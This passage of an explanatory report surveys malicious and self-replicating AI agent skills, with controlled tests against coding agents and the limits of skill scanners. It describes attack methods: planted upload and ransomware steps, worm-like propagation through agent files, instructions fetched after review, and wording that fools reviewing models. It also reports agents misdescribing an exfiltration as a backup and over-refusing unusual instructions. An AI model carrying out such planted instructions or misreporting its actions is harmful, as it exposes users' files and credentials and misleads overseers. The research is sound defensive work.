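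Ordinary malware doesn't need anyone's agreement to spread. The attacker behind TrojanPony used a stolen token to put malware in a developer's projects. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model. The worm looks for a software flaw in the next machine, exploits it to get administrator rights, and starts a copy of itself there. Fixing the flaws would stop that worm but not a skill that spreads by recommendation, because agents are free to install skills that other agents suggest.

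Researchers demonstrated self-replicating prompts in 2024, before skills existed. One, Morris II, spread among email assistants that stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Morris II changed what the assistants wrote but gained no lasting control over them. A skill that edits an agent's persistent instruction files can gain that control.

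### The wake-up skill

On 5 February 2026, VirusTotal described wake-up, a skill written to spread from agent to agent. Its author presented it as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. VirusTotal compared its structure to multi-level marketing, in which sellers recruit further sellers. SKILL.md contained a command for the agent to distribute the skill. A new agent could name the agent that had referred it when registering with the author's server, which had a function called "infections" to track the spread.

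The skill also kept its agents in regular contact with the server. It installed a file named HEARTBEAT.md and told the agent to process it every four hours, which was easy because OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at set intervals. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) warns that such scheduling can amplify an attack that began with a single text. At each check, the agent was to fetch new instructions, look for updates and upload data that the skill's author called "fragments". Like money-radar's product list, these instructions could change after installation.

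VirusTotal found the recruitment orders, the tracking and the four-hour schedule in the wake-up skill itself. The content looked like an art project or a social experiment. VirusTotal reports no theft or damage, but warns that an infected agent at a company could recommend unverified software to employees. It doesn't say how many agents installed wake-up, or whether any agent recruited another. The "infections" function shows that wake-up's author wanted the skill to spread, as devinism's author did, but it doesn't show that the skill spread.

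### When a skill keeps spreading

Whether such a skill dies out depends on how many new agents each infected agent recruits on average. If an infected agent recommends the skill to c other agents, and each of them adopts it with probability p, that average is

R = c × p

Suppose each agent reaches 20 others and 3 percent of them adopt the skill. R is then 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. Ten infected agents recruit six more, those six recruit three or four, and each later group is smaller still. The expected total, including the first ten, is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25.

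If 6 percent adopt the skill instead, R is 1.2. The first ten agents recruit 12, those 12 recruit about 14, and after ten rounds the total is about 320 agents. With 20 contacts per agent, the tipping point is an adoption rate of 5 percent. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) express the same condition in terms of contacts, writing that the spread tends to grow if each agent interacts with more than 1/p others.

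The model assumes that every agent that adopts the skill passes it on, and that the agents it reaches don't already have it. In a closed group, R falls as fewer agents are left without the skill. Owners who notice and delete the skill also reduce its spread.

### Tests on OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues tested spread between unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. They planted instructions in one agent and let it approach a clean one. The instructions could reach the second agent through a malicious skill, a web page or a direct message. An attack counted as successful only if the second agent saved the instructions in AGENTS.md, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and then passed the instructions on while answering an ordinary request. The researchers ran 2,250 trials, with the following success rates in percent:

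| Model | Skill | Web page | Direct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91 | 66 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 73 | 71 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 39 | 39 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 87 | 42 | 39 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 53 | 37 | 31 |
| All five | 82 | 51 | 55 |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most web pages and messages but usually followed a skill. Skills also traveled further, averaging 4.8 hops in chains of up to five, compared with 3.0 for direct messages. Each agent in a skill chain received an exact copy of the file, while agents passing on a message rewrote it and often weakened it. For instance, a "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion".

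The 82 percent would be a poor estimate of p for a skill on a public hub. The researchers installed the skill packages in advance, so the figure apparently leaves out the agent's decision to download a stranger's skill. Infected agents also got up to three attempts at each target, each lasting up to eight conversation turns. For DeepSeek-V3.2, retries raised the success rate across all three routes from 54 to 78 percent. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels contain unrelated messages and people who may notice a strange request.

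They nevertheless project that the attack could infect about 95 percent of 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming that in each round every agent deals with five others and owners clean up only 5 percent of infections. With five contacts, even the attack's 40 percent overall success rate against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, gives an R of 2. R depends equally on the success rate, which comes from the experiment, and the number of contacts, which is assumed.

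The researchers also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, where it succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials. The skill route on OpenClaw succeeded 91 percent of the time with the same model. Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands, but the request to pass the skill on was written in ordinary language and passed the scan every time.

### Spread by messages and shared files

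Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how instructions spread between agents through conversation alone, in a simplified setup modeled on OpenClaw. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, so the instructions could survive only in their files. A program had refined the instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. The instructions also included an action, which ranged from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting files.

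Agents that had saved the instructions in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55 percent of attempts. When agents had saved the instructions in a file that didn't load automatically, the rate was only 17 percent, mostly because they failed to pass them on.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and even warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Agents with tasks spread the instructions less, often because they focused on the work and forgot.

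*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested OpenClaw agents that had no contact with each other but whose simulated owners exchanged files, such as reports and notes. Poisoned files contained instructions for the agent to remember a message and to send every file it wrote to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions into each one. In groups of 30 agents, with three poisoned files at the start, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of agents with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Early in these runs, each infected agent infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average.

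Infected agents varied widely around that average. More than half infected no other agents, while the most active fifth caused 69 percent of the infections. In the study's smaller groups, agents that opened a poisoned file adopted its message 69 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. But only 18 to 55 percent of the files that clean agents opened were poisoned. The spread therefore depended more on how often agents came across a poisoned file than on how likely they were to adopt its message.

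The attack infected far fewer agents without the attacker's server. In tests of that version on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average share of infected agents was 21 percent, because agents often left the instructions out when they wrote new files. A skill hub could replace the server by giving every new agent an exact copy of the skill, but the attacker doesn't own the hub, and its owner can delete the skill.

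A poisoned skill may still fail to spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites *EvoMal* (2026), which studied poisoned skill files in coding agents and also tried to spread the attack through social media posts. The attack never reached a second hop. By contrast, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports spread over several hops in three open-source agent programs, through persistent files and shared message channels.

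### What stopped the spread

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to SOUL.md, made the agents in *Mind Viruses* almost completely immune. Some even persuaded the infected agent to remove the self-spreading instructions. Zhang and colleagues had less success with their strongest warning, which was that agents should never change their own files because of a message, web page or skill. It reduced the success rate of attacks through skills from 81 to 50 percent across four models.

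The experiments used different models and attacks, but Zhang and colleagues also found that once the attacker's text was in the agent's own files, the model gave the warning and the attack equal authority and tended to follow whichever had clearer steps. So a warning is probably more useful against a message from a stranger than against a skill that has already changed AGENTS.md.

Restricting shell commands stopped the attacker's task but not the spread, because the agent could still edit its files and send messages. Such an agent might seem to work normally to its owner while infecting others. Running all the agent's tools in a sandbox reduced the success rate to zero, since changes to AGENTS.md disappeared with the sandbox. None of the 50 backups and active configurations that Zhang and colleagues collected from GitHub used this setting, although people who publish their settings may not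 be typical users.

### Moltbook as a channel

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, in the same week as the first reported wave of malicious skills. Meta bought it in March. People can read the forum, but only agents are supposed to post. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and the site's founder, Matt Schlicht, says they check it roughly every 30 minutes. A post recommending a skill could reach far more agents there than in a group chat, which would raise c.

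That reach is smaller than the number of accounts suggests. Moltbook listed almost 2.9 million registered agents in June, but only about 207,000 had a verified human owner. According to data exposed in February, 17,000 people owned 1.5 million of the accounts, so many of these may not be separate agents that read posts and install skills. People have also posted on the site directly, so a suspicious recommendation may come from a person rather than an infected agent.

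Attackers, or at least experimenters, have tried the channel. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

The researchers had trouble getting an infection to spread between agents through posts on a local copy of the site. Agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, unrelated posts distracted them, and infected agents' reposts were too diluted to infect other agents. The researchers got moderate spread with Gemini 3 Flash only after adding an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md. A skill can include such a script, so it might spread better than a post alone, but it would still have to get agents to run the script.

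### Whether an outbreak has happened

Nobody has documented a large outbreak of a skill spreading from agent to agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes an incident in which an agent took corrupted rules from a document that outsiders could edit and passed them to other agents, but no skill was involved.

OpenAI disclosed a related finding on 25 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's internal attack-testing system had produced injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) describes an email that instructed any agent reading it to reply in Spanish and paste the whole email into the reply. The next agent to read the reply would receive the same instruction. OpenAI saw this only in simulations and knew of no real-world case.

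Attackers have had easier ways to reach agents than getting other agents to pass skills on. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that someone who wants to influence Moltbook can flood it with automated posts without relying on agents to repeat them. On ClawHub, criminals uploaded skills in bulk, and Silverfort's test showed that a fake download count could attract users. Attackers would find recommendations between agents more useful against a company whose most valuable agents have no contact with outsiders. They might have to infect an agent that handles outside messages and rely on it to pass the instructions to the others.

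## Controlled tests against commercial agents

The skills that criminals upload show which attacks they try, but outsiders rarely see what a victim's agent does with them. Researchers therefore write harmful skills themselves, install them in an agent on an isolated machine and give the agent an ordinary task. The first paper reporting such a test is dated 24 October 2025, eight days after Anthropic introduced skills.

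### Two early demonstrations on Claude

In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it made the change, uploaded the file and reported that it had made a backup.

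Claude Code asked for permission along the way, and the researchers always chose the "don't ask again" option. Editing a slide usually involves running Python commands, and the upload also used them, so approval for the edit usually covered the upload too. A user who approved each command separately would have had a chance to stop the upload.

The same skill failed on Claude's website, which let scripts connect only to services that supply software packages. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude's reply included a link containing a password from the last slide. The network limit didn't prevent this version of the attack, but it would have leaked the password only if the user clicked the link.

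The paper gives no success rate, model version or reply from Anthropic. Liu and colleagues later counted a public skill with much the same backup instruction, "Full Upload Injected PPTX", among their 157 malicious skills. That skill may have come from a researcher's test, because Schmotz and colleagues had put their code on GitHub, which some hubs crawl automatically.

*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes a more destructive test at the security company Cato Networks. Cherny altered Anthropic's skill for making animated GIFs so that it also downloaded and ran an outside program. In a controlled environment, the skill ran MedusaLocker, real ransomware, which encrypted the test machine's files. Claude showed the user the skill's main script and asked for approval, but it didn't show what the script would download, and once the script was running, its actions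 no longer depended on the model's judgment.

Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. The company replied that skills are meant to execute code, that users see a warning first, and that "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." Anthropic gave the same answer in Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025). Cherny agrees that skills have to run code, but objects that one approval also covers whatever the code fetches later.

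Anthropic's answer leaves users to work out which skills they can trust. That would have been difficult here, because the test skill was a slightly altered copy of one of Anthropic's own. Cherny doesn't give a model version or say how many times she ran the test. The ransomware example shows how bad the damage could be, but it isn't evidence of what criminals usually do with skills.

### Skill-Inject

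*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on 202 combinations of a planted instruction and an ordinary user task, using 23 skills. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the planted instruction.

Some of the instructions were harmful in any circumstances, such as instructions to delete the whole file system or encrypt files for ransom. The table shows the percentage of these that agents carried out in a single run. The last column shows the percentage of attacks that worked at least once when the researchers tried the instruction in five different places in the file.

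| Model | Agent | Single run | At least one of five places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Codex | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 62.2 | 72.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 46.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex | 42.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 18.3 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 8.5 | 8.3 |

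The two columns use different sets of attacks and different automated judges, so small differences between them mean little. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, resisted the attacks best. Companies have since replaced all the models in the table, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Other planted instructions were harmful only in some settings. Sending a file to a backup server, for example, is harmless if the user's company runs the server. With no further guidance, agents followed such instructions in 41.0 percent of cases with Haiku 4.5 and up to 79.0 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are hard to interpret, and Schmotz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't always know whether it should refuse.

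A company policy was added to the agent's prompt to remove the ambiguity. When the policy prohibited the action, the average rate across three models fell from 46.8 to 26.1 percent. The remaining cases are clear failures. When the policy explicitly allowed the action, the average was 43.1 percent, slightly lower than with no policy. The Claude models did not generally become more willing. Some of their resistance may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow unusual instructions, which would also make them less useful with honest skills.

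Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful step was in a script. The average success rate rose from 53.7 to 62.8 percent for the plainly harmful instructions and from 53.8 to 71.8 percent for the others. The agent often ran the script without checking it. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same weakness in the OpenClaw tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues.

Schmotz and colleagues told Anthropic and some other providers about the results before publishing them. Their account of this disclosure doesn't include a reply.

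### SkillJect

An attacker whose malicious skill fails can change it and try again, and *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) automated that process. The system added a harmful step to 100 skills from ClawHub, and an agent then used each skill for a suitable task, such as preparing a database migration. If the agent refused or ignored the harmful step, the system rewrote SKILL.md and tried again, up to a set limit.

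An attack succeeded if the agent ran a hidden script, which had one of four purposes, such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor. Jia and colleagues did not require the script to achieve its purpose, since that would depend on the agent's permissions and network access. The results with Claude Code, in percent, were:

| Model used in Claude Code | Skills tested | Hidden script ran |
|---|---|---|
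| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 97.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 30 | 95.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 | 92.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30 | 90.2 |
| MiMo-V2.7 | 30 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28.7 |

The paper reports an average of 80.7 percent for Claude Code, but this covers only the first four models, three of which Anthropic didn't make. The 47.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6 is more relevant to someone using that model in Claude Code. The surrounding software made little difference. On OpenClaw, the average for the same four models was 80.5 percent, and Sonnet 4.6 ran the script in 43 percent of cases.

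An attacker wouldn't need to know which model the victim uses. Skills that the system refined against GLM-4.7 also worked on Sonnet 4.6 in 35.8 percent of cases, without further changes.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues also wrote harmful commands openly into SKILL.md, and these failed with every model. This seems to contradict *Skill-Inject*, where planted text worked more than half the time, but the two studies used different models and different wording. *Skill-Inject* often presented its harmful instructions as routine good practice, while Jia and colleagues did not disguise their open commands, which made them a weak baseline.

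A better comparison used the clean skills and malicious scripts from *Skill-Inject*. Sonnet 4.6 ran the scripts in 26.7 percent of cases with the original planted instructions, and in 48.9 percent after Jia and colleagues replaced those instructions with their own. The model and the scripts were the same, so a low rate in one study doesn't mean an agent will resist a better-written skill.

### Later tests and newer models

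*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger test of two agents in use at Transurban, a toll-road company. The researchers used six language models to turn 471 real shell commands into 2,826 innocent-looking skills. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command about 96 percent of the time and Qwen Code 72 to 74 percent. *MalSkillBench* (2026) has more malicious skills, 3,944, but it was built to test detectors.

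The agents explicitly refused for safety reasons in only 1.99 percent of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without running it. Qwen Code also sometimes declined steps that were unrelated to the task. This could protect users even when the agent doesn't recognize the danger, and may partly explain why Qwen Code tried to send data out in only 38.5 percent of the relevant runs, compared with 95.5 percent for Gemini CLI.

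The Qwen Code figures are less certain. Three language models judged the runs, and they agreed on the Qwen Code runs no more often than chance would predict. Yang and colleagues took the majority verdict, applied some fixed rules and found that the results matched human judgments well. They warn that a single judge could have misstated Qwen Code's rate by more than 20 percentage points.

Averages can also hide large differences between skills. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested hand-written skills in a simulated coding agent, whose commands returned prepared output instead of running. The average attack success rate was 66.8 percent with GPT-5.4 and 33.3 percent with Sonnet 4.6. But the Sonnet figure combines 40 runs in which the attack always worked with 80 in which it never did, so a user's risk would have depended almost entirely on which skill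 they had installed.

The same study found that the models resisted all 140 hand-written attacks in a browser, which is a reason for caution about newer results from Anthropic. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, and Claude Opus 5 then did better. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases on that test, and in none of 129 browser scenarios.

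A model that ignores commands on a web page may still follow them in a skill, which the user installed for its instructions.

In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) included skills in a test of newer models. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 in each of three agents: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Each combination faced the same 450 attacks, and an attack counted as successful only if machine records confirmed the harmful effect. This standard is stricter than the one in *SkillJect*, where starting a script was enough.

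The highest success rate was 68.44 percent, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 in Codex. It covers nine ways of reaching an agent, including skills, files, saved memory and messages from other agents, so it isn't a success rate for malicious skills alone. Kuang and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the results more than the choice of agent, so DeepSeek's rate is a poor guide to the rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

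### From a success rate to a number of victims

In all these tests, the researchers had already installed the skill and chosen a task that called for it, so the results measure only how often the agent then obeys it. A real attacker also needs people to install the skill and ask for something that makes their agent open it. Suppose 1,000 people see a malicious listing, 20 install the skill, and 10 later make such a request. If the agent obeys 29 percent of the time, as Opus 4.6 did in *SkillJect*, about three people are affected.

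People who keep a skill may use it many times. If each use carried an independent 29 percent risk, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten uses would be about 97 percent (1 − 0.71¹⁰). Repeated use would matter much less if some skills' attacks succeed nearly every time and others' never do, as the Sonnet 4.6 results suggest.

Criminals also may not write skills as effective as the ones in these studies. Jia and colleagues collected malicious skills from public sources and ran them on four agents. Only a small fraction of the malicious instructions had the intended effect, and the agents refused or ignored the rest. This is reassuring about the collected skills, at least with those agents, but it is weak evidence about ClawHavoc, where a person could follow the fake setup steps without the agent's help. Criminals can also copy the more effective methods that researchers have published.

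### AIR's 26,000 agents

In June 2026, AIR Security, the company that later described TrojanPony, tested whether people would install a deceptive skill. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR created a skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The company submitted it to a popular collection of skills on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared to have the collection's roughly 36,000 stars. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

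The skill told agents to follow setup instructions on an outside website that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR counted these messages and said it had reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

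If the count is accurate, it covers agents that ran the script, not just downloads, as in Silverfort's test. The Hacker News points out that only AIR has reported the figure and that AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

Johannes Hoppe, a software developer, looked for evidence independent of AIR's account. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), he reports that the skill was still on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR published it. The skill's SKILL.md contained instructions for the agent to treat the outside documentation as authoritative, install what was missing and avoid bothering the user with the details, but it contained no malicious command. The documentation's address included the name Stitch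 but did not belong to Google.

The file therefore confirms how the skill was meant to work. It can't show how many people installed the skill, when AIR changed the outside page or how many agents ran the script. Those details depend on AIR's own records.

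## Why a skill written in plain language is hard to inspect

Hoppe could read all of AIR's test skill without finding a malicious command, because AIR kept the changeable part on its own website. Static inspection, which means judging a skill by reading its files without running it, can't catch content kept outside those files. The files themselves are also hard to inspect, because most of a skill is ordinary prose.

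### No fixed grammar for an order

A scanner can check a Python script for the functions that open a network connection, and it can ignore the word "upload" in a comment because Python never runs comments. English has no such rules for which words an agent will act on. A command, a suggestion or a description of how the team usually works can each get an agent to upload a file, so a list of forbidden phrases will miss many versions of the same instruction.

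Searching for suspicious words also flags harmless text. To find attempts to manipulate the agent, Liu and colleagues searched for words like "always" or "must" followed by words like "run" or "execute". A manual with the line "always run the tests before publishing" would match, so they also had the language model GPT-5.2 read each skill's instructions.

A language model can recognize an instruction in many wordings, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the instruction is an attack. Many defenses against prompt injection look for instructions in places that should hold only information, such as a web page. Schmotz and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a skill, because a skill consists entirely of instructions.

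### The same text can lead to different actions

Even a reviewer who understands every sentence of a skill can't be sure what an agent will do with it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, studied skills that contradict themselves by mistake. One skill for making charts names version 6 of a software library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another. The researchers tested three models on 49 tasks built around such mistakes.

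The agents opened the skill in 97.1 percent of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the mistake and failed the task in 30 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for Qwen3.6-35B and 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These mistakes were accidental, and a model that works around a wrong version number may still follow a well-disguised malicious instruction. But models differed even more in the tests with deliberately harmful skills.

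A skill's effect also depends on the other text in the model's context, such as a company policy or another skill, and on the agent's tools. An instruction to email a file has little effect if the agent can't send email. A hub's reviewer doesn't know what other text or tools each user's agent will have.

Even the header of SKILL.md, which has a fixed format, can have different effects depending on the agent's software. An author can list there which tools the skill may use. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Claude Code applies that list when it authorizes an action, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, doesn't read it.

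In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) measured how far an agent departs from a skill's written text. They had Claude Sonnet 5 follow 39 public skills in isolated containers and compared its commands with those in SKILL.md. Only 2 of the 144 commands matched word for word. The agent added checks, changed options and split one step into several.

Much of that was harmless rewording, so Taneja and Weber also compared the kinds of action. Fifty commands (34.7 percent) were of a kind not found in the skill's code blocks. All 50 fell into the study's general category for shell commands, and none was of a more severe kind than the skill already contained. Reading the file therefore gave a fair idea of the worst that would happen with these skills. The scanners had rated them all clean, so the result may not apply to skills whose authors want to mislead a reviewer.

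### Harm that depends on facts outside the file

A skill might tell the agent to "save a copy of each file to this address." That instruction creates a backup if the user owns the address, but it steals the files if a stranger does. The wording is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who has only the skill may be unable to tell which it is.

Telling a model that an action is authorized doesn't always help it judge a skill correctly. Schmotz and colleagues asked language models to judge whether skills were safe. The models approved 88 to 99 percent of the clean skills and rejected most of those with planted instructions. But when a company policy explicitly authorized the planted action, most of the models still rejected the skill. Google's Gemini models and one small OpenAI model were the exceptions. The others seem to have caught attacks partly by rejecting unusual instructions in general,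 without working out whether the action was allowed. Newer models may do better.

Some disagreements are about what an organization allows, not about malice. Taneja and Weber examined 29,257 ClawHub skills that every scanner had rated clean. They flagged 705 for an action that many organizations don't let an agent take unattended, usually downloading a program and running it at once. They checked 100 of the 705 by hand and found that 92 did contain such an action, but none of the 92 showed any sign of bad intent. A two-person startup might accept an ordinary company's installer that a bank would forbid, so one public verdict can't suit both.

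One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705 skills, so the practice is less widespread than the total suggests. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which develops software that checks an agent's actions as they happen, and their conclusion favors that approach. The startup and the bank would still disagree even if the count were much lower.

A reviewer can use the skill's stated purpose in place of some missing facts. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a system for auditing skills, first works out which abilities that purpose requires. Network access and running commands fit a skill that puts software online, but not one that processes documents. This check would expose a calculator with a reverse shell, but it can't settle the case of a backup skill, whose purpose is to send files elsewhere. *SKILLLITE* also treats an unexpected ability as a reason to look further, not as proof of malice, because honest authors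 often write incomplete descriptions.

### Parts that look harmless on their own

Reading a file is routine, and so is sending data to a website, but a program that does the first and then the second may be stealing the file. Unit 42 locates the threat in the sequence of actions rather than in any single action.

An attack can be split across the parts of a skill. Suppose the description promises a weekly sales report, the instructions have the agent send a script's output to a reporting service, and the script adds the user's passwords to that output. A scanner that judges each part separately could pass all three, because the description is ordinary, the instructions are reasonable for a report, and the script itself sends nothing.

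Scanners that read the parts of a skill separately can miss mismatches between them. Reading the parts together, as Unit 42's Behavioral Integrity Verification does, removes much of this weakness. But honest skills often contain mismatches too. Fan and colleagues found at least one contradiction in 67.4 percent of the 488 GitHub skills they examined. A hub that rejected every skill with a mismatch would lose most of its honest ones.

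### The gap between review and use

A review covers a skill's files as they were on the day of the review. Some skills have the agent fetch more instructions or software each time it uses them, and whoever controls the outside source can change it after the review. AIR's experiment and money-radar's product list both depended on this.

Honest skills can also download new instructions after they are installed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the skill that connects agents to the forum Moltbook. Every few hours, the agent checks Moltbook's website for a new version of the skill and replaces its own copy if there is one. This is a convenient way to deliver updates, but Moltbook's operator, or anyone who broke into the site, could use it to send new instructions to every agent with the skill.

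Estimates of how many skills take instructions from outside sources depend on what is counted. PromptArmor's *50 percent of skills include external packages and urls* reports the largest total, but it counts any web address or software package, and most of these presumably supply no instructions. The count by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues covers outside sources that could control what the agent does.

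| Source | What it counted | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Any outside web address or package | 1,046,413 | 52.1% |
| AIR, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | Untrusted outside sources of instructions | 142,836 | 12.5% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Outside sources that could control the agent | 3,984 | 2.9% |

A hub could ban skills that load their instructions from elsewhere, and by the lowest figure it would lose few skills. Banning every outside address or package would remove about half of its skills, including many that need the internet to work.

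Keeping to a fixed version of a skill gives only partial protection, because an outside page that the skill refers to can still change. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* makes the same point about digital signatures, which cover only the skill's own files. If a script names a software package without specifying a version, the computer may also install a newer release that no reviewer has examined.

Other skills contain all their malicious content from the start, but it stays inactive until something triggers it. Of the undocumented functions that Liu and colleagues found in malicious skills, 18.4 percent ran only under certain conditions. A careful reader can find a condition in a script, such as a check of the date or the computer's name. A condition in plain language stands out less, because much of any manual consists of instructions for particular situations.

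Running a skill may not show whether it is malicious either. Of the 413 unconfirmed skills that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 93.2 percent contained triggers that the 60-second tests hadn't set off. The researchers call these skills dormant malware in an appendix, but hadn't seen any of them do anything harmful. Legitimate software also has code that runs only under particular conditions, so an unused trigger is weak evidence of an attack.

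### Reviewers that read the attacker's text

Language models are the obvious tool for reviewing prose at this scale, but an attacker can include instructions to the reviewing model in a skill. The model receives its reviewing instructions and the skill's text in one stream, just as an agent does, so the attacker may be able to change the verdict without changing what the skill does.

This doesn't require an explicit command to approve the skill. Authors often explain their instructions, and a good explanation is often what distinguishes a sensible step from a suspicious one. A reviewer will approve attacks if it believes every explanation, but it will reject legitimate skills with unusual requirements if it believes none. To check an explanation, the reviewer would need the same outside facts it lacks in the backup case.

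Unit 42 acknowledges that its method would not work against someone who had read about it and wrote descriptions to confuse its model. Taneja and Weber cite a study by Saha and colleagues in which skills got past scanners 36.5 to 100 percent of the time through wording alone. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security company Trail of Bits reports that it got malicious test skills past several public scanners in June 2026.

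A deceived reviewer does less direct damage than a deceived agent because it does not need access to anyone's email or files. At worst, it gives a wrong answer, but thousands of people may rely on that answer.

Taneja and Weber avoid this problem by checking each command against fixed rules just before the agent runs it. The check doesn't use the skill's text, so a reassuring description can't change the result. But it can't detect harm that involves no forbidden action, such as money-radar's biased financial advice.

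### What is new compared with program code

Nobody can fully judge program code by reading it either. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send out a password, it could also be used to tell whether a program finishes. Someone could take any program that never sends a password and add a line at the end that sends one. The new program would send the password only if the original program finished, so the checker's answer would show whether it does. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can do this for every program.

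Security analysts get around this by cautiously listing every place where a script might open a network connection, including some it will never reach. The list is often still short enough to be useful. An equally cautious list for a sentence in SKILL.md would have to include every action the agent can take, because no rule limits which actions a model may take in response to a given sentence.

Programmers can also keep commands and data apart. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives the example of a website that sends a database its query and the visitor's search term through separate channels, so the database can't mistake the term for part of the query. An agent receives a skill's instructions and the documents the agent works on through the same channel.

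A model following a written skill is also less predictable than a script, which usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. The model's response can vary, and its maker may later replace the model. A review of the skill can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the text.

*SkillSpec* (2026), which compares what a skill is supposed to do with what it does, found that reasoning about code was consistently reliable. The main obstacle was working out what vaguely worded instructions were meant to achieve. This matters because few skills contain code. Even among software engineering skills, *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that only 13.6 percent included executable code.

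### How much inspection can still catch

Attackers often put in less effort than these arguments assume. Liu and colleagues argue that a hub could have stopped the 85 brand impersonations with almost no effort by comparing new uploads with each other, because the skills shared so much text. Nearly all of the 85 also collected credentials and ran code from elsewhere, a combination found in only 5 of the other 72 malicious skills.

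Some instructions, such as the malicious email skill's demand for secrecy, are also suspicious in nearly any context. Using an automated classifier, Unit 42 labeled 96 percent of undeclared attempts to control the agent as hostile, compared with 10 percent of undeclared file operations. Nobody confirmed these labels by running the skills, but the gap suggests that honest authors seldom include undeclared instructions to control the agent.

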